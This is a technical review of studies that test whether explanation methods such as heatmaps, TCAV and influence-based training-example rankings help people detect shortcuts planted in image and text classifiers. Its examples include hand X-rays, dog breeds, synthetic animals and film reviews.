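With two kinds of model and two kinds of query, there are several pairs of explanations to compare. Let $E_s$ be an explanation from the shortcut model and $E_c$ one from the clean model, let $q$ be a query without the artifact and $q^+$ a query with it, and let $S$ be some measure of how similar two explanations are. Adebayo and colleagues define three measures:

| Measure | Comparison | What high similarity means |
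|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | $S(E_s(q^+),\, g)$ | The explanation points to the artifact |
| Cause for concern | $S(E_s(q),\, E_c(q))$ | Nothing alerts the user to the fault |
| False alarm | $S(E_c(q^+),\, E_s(q^+))$ | The clean model looks as suspicious as the faulty one |

The symbol $g$ stands for the ideal explanation, which assigns all importance to the artifact. High similarity is good for the first measure and bad for the other two.

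The cause-for-concern measure is meant for unsuspected shortcuts, but it equates not knowing about the artifact with having no queries that contain it. If an engineer's test images come from the same hospital as the training images, some will have the tag, and the engineer will see explanations for them without knowing what to look for. None of the three measures covers that case, because known-signal detection assumes that the examiner is checking for the artifact. Testing whether an examiner would notice it requires people, or a program that hasn't been told what the artifact is.

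The measures best suit heatmaps, which are feature attributions that color the important pixels. For heatmaps, $S$ is a standard index of visual similarity. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. On the hand X-rays, four heatmap methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for a known tag but only 0.13 to 0.21 for a known blur. (Another appendix table, with differently named measures, gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on blur, so the exact size of that failure is uncertain.) The heatmaps also tended to mark the tag when the model ignored it. The clean model's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map of the tag.

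For the tag, three of the four heatmap methods had cause-for-concern scores of only 0.35 to 0.39. The measure treats low scores as good because they mean that the two models' heatmaps differed even on ordinary queries. But two clean models trained from different random starting points might differ just as much, and without that baseline it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the shortcut. Random heatmaps would also get a very good score, close to zero. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for unknown shortcuts, which allows comparisons across all types of explanation.

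Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method that estimates how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. Given example images of each shortcut, TCAV detected the models' reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. When the researchers supplied only medically sensible concepts, such as the wrist and particular finger joints, they could not distinguish the shortcut models from the clean ones. A related program, ACE, proposes concepts itself by cutting images into segments. In their trial, the cutting step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

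### Comparing rankings by class

A ranking of thousands of training images has no obvious counterpart to the ideal heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues therefore reduced each ranking to a single number, which they adapted from the identical class test of Hanawa and colleagues. For the top $k$ training examples, it is the share that belong to the same class as the query:

$$M_k(q) = \frac{\text{number of the top } k \text{ examples with label } y_q}{k}$$

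If eight of the top ten images for a pre-pubertal hand also show pre-pubertal hands, the class match is 0.8. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) notes that in the original test, random scores would be right one time in $C$ on average if the $C$ classes were of equal size. For five stages of growth, that is 0.2.

Hanawa and colleagues compare the class of the top-ranked example with the class that the model *predicted*, and in a stricter version require all of the top ten to match it. The formula above instead uses the query's *true* class, $y_q$. Suppose a tag is pasted on an image of an older teenager's hand, and a shortcut model calls the hand pre-pubertal. If the ten top-ranked images are all tagged pre-pubertal hands, the ranking gets the best possible score when compared with the predicted class and the worst when compared with the true class. This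 difference matters because a shortcut model and a clean model should differ most on this kind of query.

Each model produces one class-match value per query, and therefore a whole distribution of values. To compare the distributions from two models, Adebayo and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let $F_s(t)$ be the share of queries whose class match is at most $t$ for the shortcut model, and $F_c(t)$ the same share for the clean model. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

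$$D = \max_t \,\lvert F_s(t) - F_c(t) \rvert$$

The null hypothesis is that both sets of values come from the same distribution. The test rejects it if a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

### What the rankings revealed

When the query image contained the artifact, the training-image rankings for shortcut models had more images with that artifact near the top. Adebayo and colleagues report this for the tag, the stripes and the blur, and the test for known-signal detection rejected the null hypothesis. Heatmaps and TCAV, by contrast, both did poorly on blur even when the examiner knew about it. A ranking only has to put blurred images near the top for a blurred query, without marking where the blur is, and a program with a list of the blurred images can count them.

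For unsuspected shortcuts, the main result is that the rankings held detectable evidence of the fault only when the query image contained the artifact. Without the artifact, the test could not distinguish the class matches of the shortcut models from those of the clean ones.

Adebayo and colleagues publish the class-match values only as charts, and their test results are hard to reconcile with each other. The false-alarm measure is defined as a comparison between the two kinds of model on queries with the artifact. If shortcut models really rank more tagged images highly on those queries, and all the tagged images belong to one class, this test should probably have found a difference too, but it didn't. The paper also doesn't specify which two distributions the known-signal test compares. In practice, the false-alarm test may have compared the clean model's results with and without the artifact.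 That would fit the discussion of TCAV, where Adebayo and colleagues take the same outcome as a sign that clean models don't rely on the artifacts. The result for artifact-free queries is less affected because that comparison is clearly defined.

### Why a better class match can mislead

Adebayo and colleagues warn that the rise in tagged images might give "illusory confidence" in a shortcut model. Because the tag and the class coincide in the training set, the share of tagged images in the top ten for a pre-pubertal query is also the share that match the query's class.

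Suppose a clean model's top ten for such a query has seven pre-pubertal hands and three from the next stage. That ranking is reasonable, because neighboring stages of growth look alike. A shortcut model might return ten pre-pubertal hands, because the tag, unlike the bones, is unambiguous. The class match would rise from 0.7 to 1.0, so someone who used it to measure quality would prefer the faulty model. The appendix reports that the class match also improved for the knees in the models with planted shortcuts.

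The class match doesn't measure whether the top-ranked examples contain the tag. A better design would plant the tag in only part of the class, as Yolcu and colleagues did with their mark, and count tagged and untagged images separately. Hanawa and colleagues also come closer to what is needed with a test that merges several classes into one, for example cats and frogs into "animal", trains a model on the merged labels, and checks whether the top-ranked example for a cat is another cat. Tagged and untagged hands would be hidden groups of this kind. Influence functions passed that test 31% of the time on average, compared with 75% for gradient cosine, so a finer measure might have made influence functions look worse.

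### The linear stand-in

Adebayo and colleagues computed the influence rankings on a simpler substitute for each network, because influence functions can be inaccurate for deep networks. To build this "student", they collected the network's internal representations of the training images from all its layers, compressed them to 1,000 numbers per image, and trained a linear classifier on those numbers to imitate the network's outputs. The student's loss is bowl-shaped, as the derivation of influence functions assumes.

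The students' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the networks' outputs. Squaring that gives about 0.76, so a linear relation to the student's outputs leaves roughly a quarter of the variation in a network's outputs unexplained. The thresholds for shortcut and clean models apply to the networks, and the paper reports no spurious scores for the students. A tag that switches more than 85% of a network's predictions probably has a large effect on its student too. But the cause-for-concern comparison depends on the much fainter traces that the shortcut leaves in how a model handles images without the tag, and an imperfect imitation could easily lose these.

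A linear classifier also has a property that affects the class match. Hanawa and colleagues show that for such a classifier the dot product of two gradients splits into two factors:

$$\nabla L(q) \cdot \nabla L(z) = (r_q \cdot r_z)\,(x_q \cdot x_z)$$

The vector $x$ holds the input numbers, and the residual $r$ is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct class's probability. A query with predicted probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) whose correct class is the first has the residual (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training example of the same class with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has the residual (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), and the dot product of the two residuals is 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.19. If the training example instead belongs to the second class and has probabilities (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), its residual is (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), and the dot product is −0.11. Two examples with the same label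 can never have a negative dot product, because their residuals have the same sign in every position.

The labels alone push examples of the same class up the ranking, whatever features the classifier uses. Hanawa and colleagues found that the residuals were particularly helpful for matching classes but no better than chance at matching the hidden groups within a class. Much of gradient cosine's near-perfect class match comes from these residuals, so we can learn little about tags or bones from that score.

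Influence functions add the inverse Hessian, so their scores no longer factor into the simple product, but like the plain dot product they favor training examples with very large gradients. On a set of small photographs with ten classes, this bias lowered the class match of influence functions to 10%, the rate expected from random choice. If the same images had filled the top ranks for both kinds of model, their class matches would have agreed whatever the models had learned. This can't fully explain the hand X-ray results, because the top ranks did change when the query contained an artifact, but it could have hidden smaller differences.

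Some evidence suggests the result is not specific to influence functions. On 150 test images, Adebayo and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.88 with representer points and 0.76 with TracIn. They did not test neighbor retrieval on the network's own representations, which needs no student.

### What an undetected difference proves

Two distributions may differ even when a test fails to reject the hypothesis that they are equal, because the test may be too weak to detect the difference. Adebayo and colleagues don't report how many queries they used in each comparison, but the hand dataset has 200 test images. With 200 queries per model, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects at the 5% level only if the gap $D$ exceeds about 0.136.

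That threshold could hide the queries that matter most. Suppose 20 of the 200 test images are pre-pubertal hands without a tag. Without its main cue, the shortcut model might rank hands from other stages highest for these images, so that the class match falls from 0.9 to 0. If the other 180 queries don't change, the largest gap between the two distributions is 20/200, or 0.10, and the test finds no difference, although one query in ten has a plainly wrong explanation. Pooling the queries from all five copies of each model would lower the threshold to about 0.06 and expose this case, but the paper doesn't describe the pooling either.

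Because both models received the same queries, comparing their class matches image by image would have been more sensitive than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which treats them as two unrelated samples. The rankings could also have been compared directly. If each model returned nine pre-pubertal hands out of ten, the class match would count their explanations as identical even if they had none of those hands in common.

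Still, there is good reason to expect little difference on most artifact-free queries. When a shortcut model classifies an untagged hand as late puberty, it can't be using a tag as evidence of pre-puberty, and it may well be relying on the bones as a clean model would. A faithful explanation of that prediction should then show other hands with similar bones, and the engineer learns nothing about the tag because it played little part. (A model could also treat the absence of a tag as evidence against pre-puberty, and then a trace of the shortcut might remain.) The conclusion is therefore more believable for the typical query than the statistical test alone would justify, but it remains an open question for untagged pre-pubertal hands.

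### Cleaner than natural artifacts

A tag that appears on every image of one class and nowhere else is a very easy shortcut to learn. It also looks much the same each time, and the spurious score selects networks that depend on it almost completely. Natural artifacts are usually messier. Neuhaus (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, objects that earlier work often operates in "toy settings", and instead searches ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for harmful features already present in it. The check for reliance resembles the spurious score, since the feature must trigger the prediction of a class when it appears without the class's object.

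Medical datasets contain many of these messier artifacts. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a skin-image collection where colorful band-aids appear near harmless spots, and rulers or skin markers appear beside malignant ones. The artifacts vary in shape and position, and a ruler may be truly linked to the diagnosis if doctors measure the spots that worry them. The paper also plants artifacts in an adjustable percentage of one class, which would be a natural way to extend the X-ray test.

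Real data can also contain several shortcuts at once. *MIMM-X* (2025) plants correlations at 90% strength in its first experiments. In a later experiment on chest X-rays, it ties the diagnosis to the patient's sex and acknowledges that two other features in the data may still bias the predictions. A "pre-puberty" ranking shaped by a tag, the scanner and bones together would be much harder to interpret than one shaped by a tag alone.

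The objection means that the success on queries with the artifact is probably too optimistic, because fewer of the top ten training examples would recognizably contain a weaker, more variable artifact. The failure on artifact-free queries is harder to dismiss, since a shortcut that a model uses less should also leave fainter traces in its other predictions. But a natural correlation usually has exceptions, such as a few untagged pre-pubertal hands, and the model could get these wrong on ordinary test data. Adebayo and colleagues did not report results for such queries separately, so their test can't show whether the rankings for them would have alerted a user to the shortcut.

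## Whether people reject a model with a planted shortcut

An engineer who uses a training-point ranking looks at the top-ranked images and decides whether to trust the model. Adebayo and colleagues tested that decision in their 2022 paper by having 200 people rate models after seeing explanations of the predictions. Another group of researchers used computer-generated animals and asked people the narrower question of which features the model relied on. People did better at the second task, but they also had much more help.

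### Rating dog-breed models for deployment

The models in the rating study recognized ten breeds of dog, and some relied on a planted artifact. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The design followed a 2020 study of heatmaps in which Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Those participants saw images, predictions and heatmaps for four breeds at a time.

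In the 2022 study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. They explicitly told one group about potential shortcuts and told the other nothing about them, so the second group was in roughly the same position as the engineer with the knee model. About half of the participants had trained a model before, but only 30 were machine-learning researchers and 21 were practitioners, while 52 had no familiarity with the field. The participants were therefore more mixed than the engineers who would normally do this job.

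The table gives the median rating for each combination.

| Explanation | What the participant sees | Clean model, uninformed | Clean model, informed | Shortcut model, uninformed | Shortcut model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | A heatmap of the pixels that matter, averaged over noisy copies of the image | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | Scores for how strongly a breed depends on named concepts | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
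| Influence functions | The training images with the largest estimated effect on the prediction | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None | Only the predictions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result, apparently from comparing the average rating with the average when no explanation was given. Two sets of ratings can have the same median but different averages, as with SmoothGrad and no explanation in the first column of ratings.

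Participants who saw influence rankings gave a median rating of 3 in all four conditions. The rankings made uninformed participants more doubtful of both the clean model and the shortcut model, lowering each median by one point compared with no explanation. Both drops were significant. Informed participants also gave the shortcut model a median of 3 instead of 4, but that difference was not significant, and their median for the clean model was 3 with or without the rankings.

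If an explanation exposes the fault, people should rate the shortcut model lower than the clean one. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the shortcut model's median rating was one point lower, both among informed participants, who had been warned about shortcuts, and among uninformed ones. With influence rankings, there was no difference in either group. Without any explanation, uninformed participants gave both models a median rating of 4, while informed participants gave the clean model a 3 and the shortcut model a 4. The warning seems to have made people more suspicious of the clean model.

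These gaps are only suggestive. The reported tests compare explanations for one model at a time, not the clean model with the shortcut model under the same explanation. The paper also doesn't give the number of ratings behind each median. Ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 have the same median as five ratings of 3, even though two of the five people firmly rejected the model. So a minority could have spotted the artifact in the influence rankings and rejected the model without changing the median.

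### Why only TCAV led to a rejection

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that uninformed participants did not conclusively reject the shortcut model with any method, and that informed participants rejected it only with TCAV. The informed participants' median rating with TCAV was 2, the only median below the middle of the scale.

TCAV has an advantage here that has little to do with discovering shortcuts, because it scores only concepts that someone has defined beforehand. For the dogs, these included floppy ears, erect ears and head type. The paper doesn't specify whether participants also saw a score for the artifact. They probably did, because on the hand X-rays the medically sensible concepts alone could not distinguish the two kinds of model. If so, the explanation already listed the artifact, and an informed participant only had to see that its score was high.

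An influence ranking leaves much more for the viewer to work out, who has to suspect a tag the top images share when the obvious explanation is that they all show the same breed. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) reports a related difficulty. When people considered how to deal with a model's error, the actions they proposed depended heavily on what they thought had caused it, such as a shortcut or similarity between two classes. Someone who starts with the wrong hypothesis may never examine the feature that the retrieved images share.

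This doesn't explain why influence rankings also lowered approval of the clean model. Perhaps the retrieved images often looked irrelevant. In the identical class test, the top image from influence functions usually belonged to the wrong class. A participant who sees pugs and terriers given as the reason for "beagle" might well lose confidence in any model. This explanation is a guess, because the linear stand-ins that Adebayo and colleagues used may have produced better matches.

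The rankings made uninformed people less willing to recommend the shortcut model, so they did not create the false reassurance that similar past cases can. Neighbor retrieval might have a different effect because its top images usually do resemble the query. Adebayo and colleagues did not test neighbor retrieval, but they mention a large study by Nguyen and others in which heatmaps were no more effective than nearest training images.

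### What a deployment rating measures

To reject a shortcut model for the right reason, a person has to notice the artifact, conclude that the model relies on it, and decide that this makes the model unfit for use. A rating records only the final decision. Someone who notices the artifact but considers it harmless might give a 4, while someone who misses it but finds the explanation confusing might give a 3.

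People can recognize a planted shortcut and still accept the model. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that people in their pilot studies judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. This is a serious problem for the dog study, because confusing two breeds rarely hurts anyone. A person could reasonably approve a dog classifier that is usually right for a bad reason, but might reject an arthritis detector with the same fault.

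In the 2020 study, too, noticing a problem did not always lead people to reject the model. The shortcut there was the background, and for each of the three heatmap methods, most participants said that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Yet the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, individual ratings varied widely, and some people still recommended the model. When the fault came from wrong labels in the training data, the medians were 1, 2 and 1. Adebayo and colleagues found that people who rejected those models relied overwhelmingly on the predictions, which were visibly wrong. A shortcut model's predictions are not visibly wrong on images that contain its shortcut, which may be why people without explanations gave it a 4 in the later study.

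*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveys 97 papers that tested explanations on people. It separates trust, which includes willingness to let a model make decisions, from detection of undesired behavior, and lists 31 papers that measured trust and 15 that measured detection. A deployment rating is closer to a measure of trust, so it is weak evidence about whether people found the shortcut. Participants' reasons would help, but the 2022 paper reports only the ratings.

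Still, the rating measures the decision that affects the hospital, which a direct question about the shortcut does not. If people with influence rankings had approved the clean model and rejected the faulty one, this would have been strong evidence that the rankings work from start to finish. The actual result shows that the process failed but doesn't show which step was responsible.

### Synthetic animals with planted shortcuts

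A test can instead ask people directly what a model relies on. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) describes a program written for this purpose, which draws two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each has eight blocks, four for the spine and two at each end for the legs. Peeky has one pair of legs moved inward, while both of Stretchy's pairs point outward. Researchers can separately control the animal's color and posture, the shape of its blocks, and the background color.

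Nobody has seen these drawn animals before, so participants don't start with different amounts of knowledge about them. Schuessler and colleagues mention an earlier study with natural photographs in which some participants started reasoning about horse-riding equipment. The images also avoid the odd look of a dog pasted onto a bamboo forest, which Sixt and colleagues say makes people suspect the background.

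The pilot had 30 participants, all with academic degrees. They saw a grid of 150 images in five columns, sorted by the model's output. Images that the model confidently classified as Stretchy were on the far left, those it confidently classified as Peeky were on the far right, and borderline cases were in the middle. The participants rated the plausibility of statements about the model.

Leg position is the real difference between the animals, and 83% of participants correctly confirmed that the model used it. Only 43% identified the planted color shortcut and 47% the planted rotation shortcut. Most participants rejected the features the model didn't use, with 90% rejecting posture and 83% rejecting the background. This suggests that those who identified the shortcuts were not just agreeing with every statement, and that the rest missed them.

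### How the grid differs from a training-point ranking

The grid sorts example images by the model's output for each one, which shows how the output varies across many images. It is not a training-point ranking, which sorts training examples by their similarity to a query or their effect on it to explain the model's answer to that query. The grid has no query, and in the 2022 version its images didn't come from the training set.

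The grid shows both classes side by side, so a person can easily see if the images the model confidently labels as Peekies are mostly cubic and those it confidently labels as Stretchies are mostly round. The top ten training images for a Peeky might all be cubic Peekies, which would leave the viewer no Stretchies to compare them with. The grid also doesn't require anyone to choose a revealing query.

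When people find a shortcut with the grid, this shows that example images can be enough to reveal it, but it is not evidence that training-point rankings would. A ranking could use the same layout by showing the top examples from each class together, but neither test included this.

### What the larger studies planted

Sixt and colleagues planted two shortcuts, color and block shape. In their images, leg position runs from 0 (inward) to 1 (outward). Peekies go up to 0.52 and Stretchies start at 0.48, so legs between these values could belong to either animal. In this overlap, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue, and the color difference fades as the legs become easier to read. Block shape follows the opposite pattern. Clear Peekies have mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly round ones, but in the overlap the shape is random. Color therefore gives the model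 information that leg position doesn't, while block shape adds nothing to leg position.

To check what the model had learned, the researchers changed one feature at a time and counted how often the predicted animal changed. Changing the legs switched 41.7% of predictions, compared with 7.1% for color and 3.9% for shape. Changing the background, which should be irrelevant, still switched 2.6%. The features differed more clearly when the analysis took the direction of the effect into account. A linear fit to the change in color explained 75% of the variation in how the model's output changed, compared with 31% for shape and less than 1% for the background.

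The researchers first gave 50 people a smaller grid of 50 images to confirm that the task was hard enough. They then divided 240 new participants equally between the grid and two other kinds of explanation. Participants had to mark each of five features as relevant or irrelevant to the model and write a short justification for each choice.

**Counterfactuals** show how an image would have to change for the model to change its answer. The network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z = \varphi(x)$, and a linear formula turns that list into a score:

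$$f(x) = w^\top z + b$$

A high score means one animal and a low score means the other. Sixt and colleagues used a network whose steps can all run backward. They could therefore add a multiple of $w$ to the list and convert the result back into an image:

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

The score changes by $\alpha\, w^\top w$. For example, if $w = (3, 4)$, then $w^\top w = 25$, and $\alpha = 0.1$ raises the score by 2.5. Each row of the display showed one animal at several scores, so a participant could see the legs move and the color change together.

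**Concepts** came from a program that split the network's internal activity into ten components. The researchers kept the five that correlated best with the output, though the correlations were weak (0.21 to 0.34). They illustrated each with example images, with the corresponding regions highlighted.

### How often people found each feature

The table shows the percentage of participants who gave the correct answer. After exclusions, the columns represent 43, 71, 62 and 59 people.

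| Feature | Correct answer | Grid, first study | Grid, second study | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | relevant | 86.0 | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Color (shortcut) | relevant | 48.8 | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape (shortcut) | relevant | 74.4 | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | irrelevant | 86.0 | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | irrelevant | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
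| Average | | 73.4 | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

The first result for color probably doesn't reflect pure guessing, even though guessing between two answers would also give 50% on average. In that study, only 14% of participants called the background relevant and 28% called posture relevant, though both were irrelevant. People seem to have answered "irrelevant" unless they saw some evidence, and about half saw evidence for color. Some of them may have been right by luck, since more than a quarter of participants saw evidence for posture that wasn't there.

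People found shape more often than color, although the model relied on color more. This fits how the researchers planted the shortcuts. Shape separates the animals the model confidently classifies as Peekies from those it confidently classifies as Stretchies, and participants looked at these animals first. Color matters mainly among the borderline animals. This is a problem for inspection by eye, because the shortcut that is easier to see may not be the one that affects more predictions.

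Before collecting data, Sixt and colleagues predicted that counterfactuals would beat the grid, but the averages of 84.5% and 80.8% were not significantly different. Counterfactuals raised the detection of color from 59% to 82%, but they also raised the share of people who called the background relevant from 4% to 21%. Both differences were significant, although the researchers had not preregistered these comparisons.

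The background error came from a small flaw in the images. A second network measured how much each feature changed along the rows, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the averages were 0.662 for the legs, 0.440 for color and 0.045 for the background. In the written answers, 21 participants mentioned the background change, and 12 of them took it as a sign that the background was relevant. An explanation that helps people notice subtle shortcuts can evidently also draw their attention to irrelevant changes.

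Concepts did far worse than the grid, and worse than guessing on every feature. Participants often expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. Highlighting also can't separate features that occupy the same pixels. For example, a colored region around the whole animal could refer to its color, shape or rotation. Heatmaps have the same limitation.

In their written answers, many participants also made a mistake that could affect how people read training-point rankings. They expected every image to support a hypothesis, so a single blue Stretchy was enough for them to dismiss color. Most of them failed to find the color shortcut. Others accepted that Peekies were only *more likely* to be blue, which helped them deal with exceptions. Someone who expects every example to fit might see eight tagged X-rays and two untagged ones at the top of a ranking and conclude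 that the tag is irrelevant.

### Why the two tests differ

The two tests gave participants very different amounts of information. In the dog study, informed participants knew about potential shortcuts and the others did not. Participants in the main Two4Two studies watched three instructional videos, passed comprehension tests, and then answered questions that named each candidate feature, so nobody had to think of color on their own. Neither color nor shape was therefore an unsuspected shortcut in the sense used here, even though many people failed to identify color.

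The participants also had different reasons to pay attention. Sixt and colleagues asked a question with a correct answer and paid a £0.40 bonus for each correct response. They excluded people who failed a comprehension test twice or whose written answers showed a serious misunderstanding, so their percentages describe people who understood the task. A deployment rating has no correct answer, and each person decides how serious a fault must be before they would reject the model.

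The strength of the shortcuts would suggest the opposite result. Adding the planted artifact switched more than 85% of a shortcut model's eligible predictions, while changing an animal's color switched 7%. These measures aren't the same, but the gap is large. The dog study doesn't specify which artifact participants saw, and a blurred background would have been hard to notice. If it was a tag or stripes, participants failed to reject a model with an obvious, dominant shortcut, even though other people found much subtler ones with a simple grid.

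The most likely reason is that the Two4Two participants had a list of suspects and images arranged for comparison. The studies can't show how much the list and the arrangement each contributed, because they also differed in the task, the models and the type of explanation. Each study also left out part of the engineer's job. Sixt and colleagues never asked whether relying on color was wrong, and Adebayo and colleagues never measured whether people had seen the artifact. A test closer to that job would show people training-point rankings without a warning and ask them to describe, in their own words, what the model relies on.

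No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people reject a model with a planted shortcut in images. An older study with nine graduate students used film reviews. Recent experiments have given people other material. In *DEXTER* (2025), researchers trained a classifier with and without a gender bias, and 100 crowd workers rated from 1 to 5 how well the written reports about it reflected whether the bias was present. The participants judged a report's description of the bias and didn't have to find it in a set of images.

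*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses people to correct a model instead. A person sees an original image beside a counterfactual version and decides whether to add the new version to the training data or discard it. The control is a "random teacher" that adds or discards images at random, which shows whether the improvement comes from the judgments or just from the extra images. This task is easier for people than judging a ranking of training points, because the altered image already shows the change.

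## Words planted in film reviews

Training-example explanations do not show which features of a retrieved example made it influential. A person comparing ten X-rays side by side may see that they share a tag, but ten film reviews can easily run to 2,000 words, and the shortcut may be a single word. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* that showing whole examples leaves the user to guess what was relevant in them, and they propose marking the influential words too. The older study, with nine graduate students, tested this remedy.

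### From influential reviews to influential words

Training-feature attribution measures how strongly a training example's influence on the query depends on each part of that example. Koh and Liang had already derived the basic quantity, which is the gradient of the influence score with respect to the training example's input $x$:

$$\nabla_x I(z,q) = -\,\nabla_\theta L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

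This formula differs from the influence score only in its last factor. Instead of the gradient of the loss on the training example, it uses the rate at which that gradient changes with the input. The result has one entry for each number in the input, and a large entry means that a small change to that number would noticeably change the example's influence on the query.

The same step works for other scores. With neighbor retrieval, the gradient shows which words move the training review's representation toward or away from the query's. In both cases, a word can receive a high value even if the query doesn't contain it. This is the main advantage over feature attribution, which can only mark words in the query.

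The method needs a further step for text because a language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and the gradient has one entry for each number. Pezeshkpour and colleagues average these entries to get a single value per word. The sign of the average separates words that raise the score from words that lower it, but large positive and negative entries can cancel out. For example, a word with the gradient (3, −3) gets an average of 0, while a word with the gradient (1, 1) gets 1, although the first gradient is three times as long.

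In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted invented words in film reviews and online comments to test methods that highlight words in the query. When only the planted words determined the label, BERT models trained on the altered data got at least 99.7% of the test examples right. Models trained on the original data got 50%, so the first group clearly relied on the planted words. Even so, some of the most popular versions of the highlighting methods did poorly at finding those words, and choices such as how to combine the gradient's entries had a significant effect. Highlights in training examples use the same kind of gradient and are probably just as sensitive to these choices.

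To choose the training examples, Pezeshkpour and colleagues used either neighbor retrieval or relative influence, which is gradient cosine with an adjustment for the curvature of the loss:

$$\mathrm{RIF}(z,q) = \cos\!\big(H^{-1/2}\,\nabla_\theta L(q,\hat\theta),\; H^{-1/2}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big)$$

They calculated it for only the last layer of BERT. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had found that calculating influence scores took about five minutes per query for BERT's top five layers and less than a hundredth of a second for the last layer. The two rankings were highly correlated.

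### Pooling words across many reviews

Even with words marked, the user still has many reviews to read, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tried two ways of condensing the marked words into a short list.

One method is to count the words with the highest attribution. For a given query, a program takes the top 10% and the bottom 10% of the training-point ranking, which is 1,000 reviews if the training set has 5,000. It keeps the word with the highest attribution in each review and sorts these words by how often they occur. If "8" is the top word in 60 of the 1,000 reviews and no other word is in more than 25, the user sees "8" first in the list. Someone who read only ten of the reviews might well not encounter it.

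The other is to train a small classifier to separate the top 10% of reviews from the bottom 10%, using only which words each review contains, and show the user the words with the highest weights. A word like "the" occurs in both groups and gets little weight, while a word that is common only among the most influential reviews gets a high weight. The paper counts this as training-feature attribution, although the method needs only the ranking and not a gradient for each word.

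Both lists consist of single words, which limits what they can show. Bastings and colleagues point out that a "3" is a sign of a negative review only in a phrase such as "3 out of 10". A list would show "3" and "10" separately, leaving the user to connect them. Neither list can show word overlap between two sentences, so for such patterns Pezeshkpour and colleagues have people look at the retrieved examples with the words marked.

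### Nine students and three sets of planted words

The user study had a classifier that labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut in its training data:

- **Adjectives.** They chose six neutral words that were equally common in positive and negative reviews: regular, cinematic, dramatic, bizarre, artistic and mysterious. They inserted one of these at random before a noun phrase in every positive review that had one.
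- **First names.** In positive reviews that mentioned any names, they replaced them with Jacob, Michael, Ethan, Emma, Isabella or Emily.
- **Pronouns.** They kept male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones, and changed the rest to "they", "them" and "their".

These words nearly determined the label in the training data, but in the test set the researchers added them to positive and negative reviews alike. A model that had learned that "bizarre" means a good review would therefore misclassify some negative test reviews.

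The nine participants were graduate students in machine learning and language processing who had worked with similar models. Each did three tasks, each with a different kind of explanation and a different kind of planted word, paired at random. In each task, they saw ten test reviews that the model had misclassified and had to name the most probable artifacts and the label that went with each. They could also type in their own text to see how the model classified it.

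| Explanation | Planted words identified | Correct label for the artifact | Inputs tried | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 100% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Query with its important words marked | 31.6% | 100% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews with words marked | 47.0% | 94.5% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Participants who saw only influential reviews found almost none of the planted words. Their score of 3.7% is roughly two correct words out of 54, if the score counts individual words and each set has about six. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that participants mostly gave up early in this condition, which is consistent with the small number of inputs they tried.

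The design helps to explain why. Each positive training review got only one of the six adjectives, so each adjective would appear in only one or two of every ten positive reviews retrieved, unless the ranking favored the one in the query. Someone looking for a word shared by all the retrieved reviews would not find one. They would have to notice that "bizarre" in one review, "regular" in another and "cinematic" in a third are out of place. Real shortcuts can vary in the same way, so this difficulty is fair, but it makes the task much harder than finding the same tag on ten X-rays.

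The advantage of marked training words over marked query words is far less certain. With nine participants, one person who finds every planted word instead of none raises the average by 11 percentage points, so two such people would more than account for the gap between 31.6% and 47.0%. The random pairing could also have produced this gap if the easier kinds of planted word happened to be paired more often with marked training reviews. The gap between unmarked and marked training reviews is more convincing, because it would take almost four such people out of nine to produce it.

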